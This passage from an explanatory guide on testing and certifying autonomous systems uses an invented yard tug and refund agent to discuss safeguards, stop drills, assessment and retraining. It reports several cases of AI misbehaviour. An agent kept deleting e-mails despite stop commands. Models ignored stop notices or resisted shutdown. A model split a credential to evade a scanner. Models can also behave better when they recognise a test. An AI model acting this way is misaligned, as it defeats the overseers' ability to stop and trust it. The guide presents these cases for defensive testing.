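| Fewer tools | An e-mail has gone to the wrong customer | The tester asks the agent to notify a customer. No message may leave by any other route. |
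| Simpler fallback model | The main model is unavailable | The tester cuts the connection halfway through a refund. The customer must receive exactly one payment. |
| Halt with rollback | An operator's stop | The tester stops the agent after each step. Every refund must end up completed, cancelled or on a list for staff. |

A mode in which the agent asks before acting needs a time limit on the wait for an answer, as did the driverless taxis that waited for confirmation. If no clerk answers a refund request within a day, the request should go to another person for approval rather than be paid automatically. The tester should also put a few incorrect refunds in the queue to check whether clerks catch them, because a clerk who approves 200 an hour may no longer read each request.

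In read-only mode, the agent should hold credentials that do not permit changes. An instruction not to change anything is a much weaker safeguard, because it depends on the model following it. An agent with read-only access can still do harm by showing one customer's address to another, so the tester should check for that.

The fallback model needs the full set of tests rather than a short check that it responds. Zhu and colleagues found that, among six open models, the success rate without faults rose by about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. A smaller fallback will probably make more mistakes, so the shop could lower its refund limit to €30 while the fallback is in use.

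Rollback works best inside a database, where a program can discard unfinished changes. Elsewhere it usually means a second action that compensates for the first, such as charging a customer again to reverse a refund, and that action can also fail. Developers should therefore put irreversible steps, such as sending e-mails, last. They should also have an ordinary program carry out the rollback, rather than the model whose behaviour caused the halt.

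### Limits that do not depend on the model

A permission check before each action is the simplest limit on an agent. In Xu's trials, a program that refused actions with invalid authorisation carried out none of the 100 unauthorised actions, while a program that let them through carried out all 100. The version that refused them was no slower and needed none of the crash-recovery mechanisms, so developers have little reason to omit the check.

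Spending limits are easy to specify but also easy to implement incorrectly. The refund agent could pay a €180 return as two refunds of €90, each within the limit for a single refund, so the program has to add up all the refunds for one return. Two copies of the agent running at once can also break the daily limit. If both read a daily total of €1,900 and each then pays €100, the total reaches €2,100. The program must reserve the amount before it pays, and the tester should check this by starting both payments at the same moment.

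Limits on steps and time end runs that would otherwise never finish. Iannillo and colleagues stopped each run after 3,000 seconds or after 25 to 40 rounds, depending on the framework, because some of the faults in their tests left a tool call without a response. Hitting a limit also interrupts the agent, so the tester should check what the agent leaves behind if it runs out of steps after making a payment but before recording it.

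A circuit breaker cuts off a tool that keeps failing. For example, after five failed calls within a minute, the program might block calls to the payment service for a minute, then allow one trial call. Without the breaker, if 200 refunds are waiting and each agent run may take 40 steps, a failed payment service could receive up to 8,000 useless calls. A breaker that counts errors will not cut off a tool that returns plausible but wrong data. To test the breaker, the tester switches the service off, counts the calls that still arrive, and switches it on again to see whether the backlog clears without double payments.

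### Stopping an agent that is running

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails in her inbox it would archive or delete, and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small trial inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed earlier conversation to make room, and she says her instruction got lost in the process.

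An OpenClaw agent began deleting the e-mails of a Meta AI director. Screenshots show that she told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm, and that it carried on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, where she ended every process. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of e-mails.

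The explanation is Yue's own, but it points to two design faults that testers can look for. Her ask-before-acting mode existed only as a sentence in the conversation, so the agent could still delete when that sentence disappeared. Her stop command was also only a message for the model to read. A trial with a full-sized inbox might have exposed both faults, but she tested the agent on a small inbox that did not match the conditions in which she later used it.

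Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, compared asking an agent to stop with forcing it to stop. Each of six models was working on a simulated task when a stop notice appeared in a tool's output. When the decision was left to the model, the agent stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, and each of the other five models stopped in at most 5 of 20. When the program around the model ended the run as soon as the notice appeared, all 120 runs stopped without another action. Operators should prefer this second method because its design gives the model no further turn in which to act.

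Making the notice easier to see did not solve the problem. In an earlier experiment with two OpenAI models, the agents acknowledged a notice placed directly in the conversation in all 20 runs, but finished the task anyway. In other tests, some models have tried to prevent a shutdown despite instructions to allow it.

Ending the model's run may still leave work in progress. *Homeland Security Newswire*, in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, describes a "stand-down drill", which checks that a stopped agent has lost its access to other systems and is no longer doing anything, including when it works in a team. For the refund agent, the drill could run like this:

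1. Start several refunds, with some payments queued and a second agent helping.
2. Give the stop command and note the time.
3. Count every payment, entry and e-mail after that moment, using the other systems' own records.
4. Try the agent's credentials; every system must reject them.
5. Check for helper agents and scheduled jobs that are still running.
6. Establish the state of each open refund.

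An operator may want to change a task instead of ending it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents based on six models and found that they often continued with outdated assumptions after the user revised the task. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) argues that when a new run replaces an old one, the old run must lose its authority and none of its stored output may take effect. A tester can check this by changing a refund from €80 to €40 while the agent is working and confirming that the payment service never receives the first amount.

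An agent also has an equivalent of a stopping distance, which is its rate of action multiplied by the delay before it is stopped. If the refund agent pays one customer every six seconds, and the operator needs 90 s to notice a fault and stop it, 15 more payments go out, worth up to €1,500. Carlucci and colleagues point to a monitoring delay of 30 minutes in the material they analysed on AI companies. In that time the agent could make 300 payments. A good limit caps the damage done before an operator can react. Here, if each payment were €100, the daily limit would stop the agent after 20 payments.

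### Who may give the order

Somebody also needs the authority to stop the agent. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents name a party who may expand an agent's deployment but none who may reduce it. They conclude only that an outsider cannot check whether companies have such a person. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the same question about agents built into business software, where either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might claim the right to decide. The shop should name a person with this authority for every shift and have that person carry out the drill.

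IT Brew reports that two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". Neither proposal gives testers a limit on how many payments an agent may make after a stop command.

Official guidance on agents is new. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, and NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. At launch, neither set pass or fail limits for tests, so the developer and the tester still have to agree on their own limits. Both programmes may have published newer documents by the time a test begins.

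### OpenAI's pause and limited restart

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, after it showed unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. In one case, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together later, so that the whole credential never passed through the scanner.

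A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss a problem that spans several actions, just as a limit per payment can miss a large refund split into smaller ones. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to retain instructions over long runs and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

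Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that all the ones they missed were of low severity, but it gives no figures. One missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, but it timed out before it could run. The low rating makes sense only if it is based on what happened. The command would rank higher in a failure table that rates severity by the worst plausible outcome.

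OpenAI acknowledges that a replay does not always lead the model to attempt the same action. A replay without an incident may therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model never tried, so the tester has to repeat each situation and count only the runs in which the attempt occurred. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since the restart, which is encouraging but rests on the company's own observation of limited use.

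OpenAI stopped the model, turned the failures into tests, changed the safeguards, tested them and then restored access for a limited group. This order is worth copying. For example, a shop could restart its refund agent in ask-before-acting mode and stop requiring approval only after an agreed number of correct refunds.

### When the model recognises the test

The calculations for failure-free runs assume that the agent behaves the same way in the test as in actual use. This is true of a tug's brakes, but a language model may detect signs of a test, such as customer names like "Test User 7" or returns that all arrive at the same second, and respond more carefully than it would to a real customer.

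Suppose the refund agent makes a serious error in 2% of ordinary returns but none when it recognises a test. It should fail a test that requires 299 runs without a serious error, and if it never recognised the test, it would pass only about once in 400 attempts. If it recognises nine test runs out of ten, its error rate in the test drops to 0.2%, and it passes 55% of the time. If it recognises every run, it always passes, however many runs the test includes.

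An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of an exercise, as models did in Anthropic's security tests. An agent that believes its real customers are invented may be careless with their money.

OpenAI concedes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. A tester can narrow the gap by using past returns with their original wording, errors and timing, and by letting the agent process live returns without permission to pay. Comparing its decisions on the same returns with and without obvious signs of a test roughly measures how much recognizing a test affects its behavior. If the agent behaves better with the signs, the results from the obvious tests should not count towards the failure rate. If it behaves the same, the result is reassuring only if the disguised version was convincing.

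Testers can learn something by checking the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the absence of such remarks proves little, because the model may respond to a cue without mentioning it. The strongest evidence comes from safeguards that work the same way whatever the model has noticed. For example, the payment service will refuse a €101 refund from the agent both in a test and in live use, provided the settings are the same.

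## Judging the evidence and keeping the verdict valid after changes

When testing ends, the manufacturer of the hypothetical tug has a list of requirements, a failure table and records of about 900 test runs. An assessor then decides whether this evidence shows that the tug conforms. The decision applies to one version of the tug in one yard, so the manufacturer also needs rules for what happens when the software, the yard or the operator's job changes.

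### The assessor's procedure

The work has six steps:

1. Check that the requirements are older than the results.
2. Trace each failure class to a safeguard, a mode and a test.
3. Sample the raw records.
4. Repeat selected tests.
5. Grade the nonconformities, meaning the requirements that the system or its evidence does not fulfil.
6. State the limits of the verdict.

A manufacturer can turn a failure into a pass by changing the requirement after the trial, so the assessor compares the date of the signed test plan with the time stamps of the first runs and asks for every earlier version of the plan. A later change can be legitimate. For example, after the operators' poor results at 15 km/h, the manufacturer might decide to rely on operators only at 5 km/h. It then needs a new requirement, a safety case that no longer counts the operator as a safeguard at 15 km/h, and a new trial. The report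 must still list the old trial.

For the tracing, the assessor draws up a table with one row per failure class, and every empty cell is a finding. The class "camera out of position" might have a safeguard and a mode but no test, because the testers covered the lens in every run and never tilted the mount. The assessor also traces from the software back to the requirements to find functions that nobody asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby call this check innocuity, and it requires that any part of the implementation that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable effect. A leftover trade-fair mode that lets the tug drive at 25 km/h would fail this check.

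The assessor, not the manufacturer, picks which records to examine and works out their verdicts again from the logs and videos. If 5% of the records were wrong, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong record. The assessor should also read the record of every aborted run, because a tester who dislikes a result can easily label the run "aborted".

The repeated tests should include those with the smallest margins and the worst possible outcomes. The tug stops only 0.1 m inside its 6.5 m limit, for example, so slightly worn tyres could make it fail. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft UN technical regulation, says that vehicle regulators may also require demonstrations, audits or additional tests to support a manufacturer's claims.

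The usual grades for nonconformities come from management system audits. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify such systems, defines a nonconformity as major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can add up to a major one. For a safety test, a sensible adaptation is to grade a nonconformity as major if the system can enter an unsafe state, or if there is serious doubt that a required reaction works. The difficulty of the repair should not affect the grade, since a major nonconformity may take only one line of code to correct.

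The verdict has to include the software version, the hardware, the operating domain, the confidence level and the assumptions behind it, such as fog occurring twice per 1,000 hours. In product certification, someone who took no part in the evaluation makes the final decision, which reduces the temptation to defend months of one's own work.

### Self-assessment, customers and independent bodies

| Assessor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
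|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the system and can assess every version | Profits from a favourable verdict |
| The customer | Knows the yard and has to live with the tug | May lack access to the software, and may want the tug by a certain date |
| An independent body | Has no interest in selling or using the tug | Sees what the manufacturer shows it, and often depends on the manufacturer's fee |

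An independent assessor still needs the skill and access to judge the system. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a US car makers' group, argues that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess automated driving in complex situations. The tug's buyer should ask what the assessor was allowed to see, who chose the assessor, and whether the assessor would still have been paid after a negative verdict.

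Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, providers assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves, including hiring software. Biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications for the requirements on the system. Products such as medical devices follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, which then also covers the AI requirements. The invented tug follows the Machinery Regulation, so whether it needs an outside assessment depends on the unsettled meaning of "self-evolving behaviour".

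Whether a manufacturer's safety case for an automated road vehicle gets an outside review depends on the country. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN regulation, while the technical regulation for other countries provides for a designated assessor, depending on the jurisdiction. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warned the US road safety regulator that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" under US self-certification unless somebody independent evaluates them.

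### A verdict on the invented tug

This verdict covers fog and loss of the radio link. Operator control would have a verdict of its own.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Yard tug, software version 3.2.1 |
| Scope | Reactions to fog and to a lost link, at up to 15 km/h on dry, level asphalt |
| Evidence | 299 fog-monitor runs and 598 fallback runs, which the manufacturer reports as free of failures; run 42, which combined both faults; 59 records checked; 20 runs repeated |
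| Major nonconformity | After losing its link in fog, the tug accepted a release while visibility was still 12 m. The assessor reproduced this in five out of five attempts. |
| Minor nonconformity | Four fallback runs have no recording of the parking brake |
| Decision | Conformity has not been demonstrated |

Accepting the release is a major nonconformity because the tug left its safe state and drove in visibility in which nobody had shown its recognition model to work. The software had stored only one reason for stopping, so other combinations of causes may have the same problem. Six causes lead to the Stopping mode, so the manufacturer has 30 ordered pairs to test after the repair.

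Without the four incomplete runs, the remaining 594 fallback runs show with 94.9% confidence, instead of the required 95%, that the failure rate is within the tolerated 0.5%. Nothing suggests that the brake failed. If the recordings are missing for a reason unrelated to the brake, such as a full memory card, the nonconformity is minor and four additional runs will correct it. If the recorder tended to stop when the brake did not engage, the missing data would hide failures and the nonconformity would be major.

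The repair creates version 3.2.2, and the assessor has to decide which of the old results are still valid. The code that stores the reasons for stopping is conventional software, so engineers can trace what uses it. If they show that the braking commands are unchanged, repeating a sample of the 598 fallback runs may be enough.

### Why retraining is different

Retraining the tug's recognition model does not allow this kind of tracing. Suppose the tug keeps stopping for orange tarpaulins. Its developers add pictures of tarpaulins, labelled "not a person", and train the model again. In a drastically simplified model with two features, each scored from 0 to 1, an object counts as a person if

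0.6 × upright + w × orange ≥ 0.4

Retraining lowers the weight w from 0.5 to 0.2.

| Object | Upright | Orange | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarpaulin | 0 | 1 | 0.50, person (wrong) | 0.20, not a person |
| Standing worker without a vest | 1 | 0 | 0.60, person | 0.60, person |
| Kneeling mechanic in an orange vest | 0.2 | 1 | 0.62, person | 0.32, not a person (wrong) |

The correction fixed the tarpaulin problem, but the tug no longer recognises the mechanic. In a model of this kind, a training step on one picture changes each weight in proportion to the corresponding feature of that picture. Any other picture's score changes in proportion to the sum of the products of the two pictures' corresponding features, so it stays the same only if that sum is zero. A deep network has millions of weights and also learns its features, so its developers cannot predict which other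 pictures a correction will affect.

A conventional partial retest would use tarpaulins and perhaps a few standing workers, and the new version would pass. Even a full retest can mislead if the tester compares only totals. Suppose the manufacturer keeps 5,000 recordings of people in the yard. The old version missed the person in 50 of them, and the new one does so in 30. Comparing the results recording by recording might show that the new version corrected 38 misses and introduced 18. If 15 of the 18 newly missed people were kneeling, retraining has created a new failure pattern.

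Replaying all the recordings takes little effort, so the manufacturer should do it after every retraining and then repeat the physical tests that depend on the model. It should also add new recordings regularly, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same 5,000 recordings will eventually overfit it to them.

Good separation between components reduces the retesting needed after a change. Bloomfield and Rushby describe partitioning, in which engineers protect the critical parts of a system from the rest. If the tug's fog sensor, laser program and brakes take no data from the recognition model, their test results remain valid when the model is retrained. Frequent retraining is therefore another reason to keep the model out of the emergency braking.

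A model that keeps learning in operation changes too often to be retested. Adelard points out that the model's developers would have to show that all possible changes in its behaviour are safe, and considers this infeasible in most cases. The tug's manufacturer can collect pictures continuously, but should keep the model fixed between assessed versions.

### What should trigger a retest

The manufacturer should agree on the triggers with the assessor before the first release, when nobody is yet in a hurry to ship an update.

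| Trigger | Invented example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | New pictures of tarpaulins | All recordings, and every physical test that depends on the model |
| Conventional code | The software now stores all reasons for stopping | Tests of that function and of everything that uses it |
| Hardware | A different camera | Perception tests, delays and camera faults |
| Operating domain | The tug also works in snow | The hazard analysis, then the requirements and tests it affects |
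| People | One operator now watches three tugs | The trial of operator control |
| Supplier | The provider replaces the language model behind the refund agent | All tests of the agent |
| Experience | An event that fits only the unclassified row | The failure table, then tests of the new class |

Changes made by a supplier are the easiest to miss, because a developer who rents a language model over the internet may receive a new version without doing anything. The refund agent's developer should specify a fixed version where the provider offers one. Running the same hundred invented refunds every night would give some warning if the agent's behaviour changes anyway.

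The operating domain can also grow gradually, for example when a yard owner lets the tug work a little later each evening. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft UN rules were unclear about how manufacturers should manage changes to the domain after certification.

### Change plans approved in advance

A full assessment before every update can delay safety improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem for medical devices with a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts:

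- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests with acceptance criteria, and the release of updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together

After authorisation, the manufacturer may make the changes described in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The plan does not cover the release of an update that fails the acceptance criteria. A change that the plan does not describe may need a new submission.

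The manufacturer of the yard tugs could agree on a similar plan with its assessor, although the FDA has no authority over tugs. The plan might permit retraining every three months with pictures from the same yard and type of camera. The new version could not miss more people in total than the old one, or miss anyone within 8 m whom the old one detected. It would drive one tug for 200 hours before the others received it, with the old version ready to reinstall. The plan would not cover a higher speed, snow or a second yard.

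Small losses can accumulate under such a plan. If each update is allowed to raise the share of missed people by 0.1 percentage points, ten updates can raise it from 1% to 2% without breaking the rule. The protocol should therefore compare every update with the version the assessor originally approved, as well as with the latest one.

The AI Act normally requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. For a system that continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

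### Monitoring and reporting in service

Monitoring in service tests the assumptions behind the verdict. The tug's fog monitor, for example, is allowed one false alarm per 50 hours, or about ten in 500 hours. If the log contains 18 for that period, the monitor has probably changed or was never as good as the tests suggested, because at the permitted rate 18 or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time. The manufacturer should decide beforehand how many false alarms require a response and what that response will be, such as inspecting the sensor within a day.

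Event counts need a measure of exposure. Four contacts with obstacles in 40,000 hours are a much better record than two in 5,000. For this reason, Consumer Reports asks for the distance driven under automation. It also asks that each event report state whether the vehicle had left its operating domain, whether a relevant part had failed, whether the system had asked for help or started a fallback, and whether remote staff were involved. These details would let the tug's manufacturer assign most events to a failure class.

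The conditions have to match as well. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Comparing robotaxis on easy streets with average human drivers would therefore be a poor test of the software. They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a new car's automatic emergency braking prevents so many crashes that it hides the additional ones caused by its automation. The tug's manufacturer would have to compare it with human drivers in the same yard, at the same hours, on vehicles with the same emergency brake.

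UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to continuously monitor and report performance, and vehicles to carry a storage system for safety data. The draft provided for prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant ones and periodic reports on trends. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that a threshold of "medical attention" could include somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Too many trivial reports would make the serious ones harder to find, but a regulator can sort reports by severity more easily than it can learn of events that nobody reported.

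Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act impose comparable duties on providers of high-risk systems. They must follow a monitoring plan throughout the system's lifetime and report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days if somebody has died and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Like most of the Act, these articles do not apply directly to the tug.

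Experience in service can also extend a verdict. Suppose 20 of the invented tugs each work 5,000 hours in their first year, 100,000 hours in all. Assessors can have strong prior confidence in the brakes and the laser program, so for these about 10,000 failure-free test hours, a tenth of the year's total, are enough to support that year. If the year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours can support a second year with 200 tugs. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. It cannot work for the recognition model unless assessors have the same prior confidence in it.

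An update weakens such a record because the hours were logged on the old version. Koopman and Widen describe adding up miles across software upgrades as problematic for the same reason. They also warn that one defective update could cause a cluster of serious crashes before the company can withdraw it. A good record with the old version therefore doesn't justify updating all 200 tugs at the same time.

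### Fixed tests or a safety case

Regulators disagree about how much a verdict should depend on fixed pass/fail tests versus a safety case. The UN forum's rules rely more on the safety case, while US vehicle standards must be objective and measurable.

Fixed tests make results comparable. If two tugs face the same dummy at the same speed, a buyer can see which one stops sooner. A manufacturer can also check for itself whether it complies. Fixed tests leave little room for persuasion, because the verdict depends on the measured braking distance rather than on how well the report is written.

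Safety cases became attractive to regulators because no practical set of tests covers every situation an automated driver may meet. The EU's 2022 approval rules, published on EUR-Lex, cite the complexity of these systems as the reason for requiring the manufacturer's documentation in addition to tests. With driver assistance, a few repeatable tests of braking or steering can be enough, since a person remains responsible for everything else. Once the software does all the driving, a car can brake well on the test track and still be dangerous because it follows other cars too closely. Manufacturers can also tune a system to a published test.

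Some claims are beyond any feasible test. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of commercial aircraft, whose critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Assessors accept such aircraft because engineers can also explain why the systems work. Other claims are not about rates, such as the claim that the tug's failure table contains every hazard its makers could reasonably have foreseen. A safety case can at least set out the evidence for such a claim so that others can challenge it.

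Critics reply that the value of an argument depends on who reviews it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that rules about a manufacturer's internal processes set no minimum level of safety and depend on the judgement of the people involved, and that third-party review does not remove this subjectivity. It also says the requirement that a vehicle drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" has no measurable standard. Consumer Reports agrees that this comparison needs objective criteria, but considers third-party review essential.

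The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 supports both complaints. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and the independent adviser had not corrected them.

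Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to withstand determined attempts to refute it, which is a better standard than convincing a willing reader. Each step must show how particular evidence supports a particular claim, and a critic searches for facts that would overturn that step. The argument should also rely, as far as possible, on the simpler systems that guard the learned component rather than on the component itself.

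A single pass mark can mislead as much as a weak argument. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. The vehicles would pass a test based on total deaths, but hardly anyone would accept them.

It is better to include fixed tests in the safety case and let no argument override a failed one. If one test required the tug to stop within 6.5 m, a tug that took 6.9 m should fail, however good the manufacturer's safety culture is. The argument would cover what the tests cannot, such as whether the staged fogs resemble those in the yard. Because the UN rules set few common limits, two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs lists guidance for the forum's November 2026 session that is meant to harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules.

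Regulators could also measure how much a verdict depends on the assessor. They could give ten assessors the same safety case with a few deliberate flaws, such as a missing test for a tilted camera, and compare what each finds. If only four notice the missing test, the review needs a better procedure before anyone relies on its verdicts.
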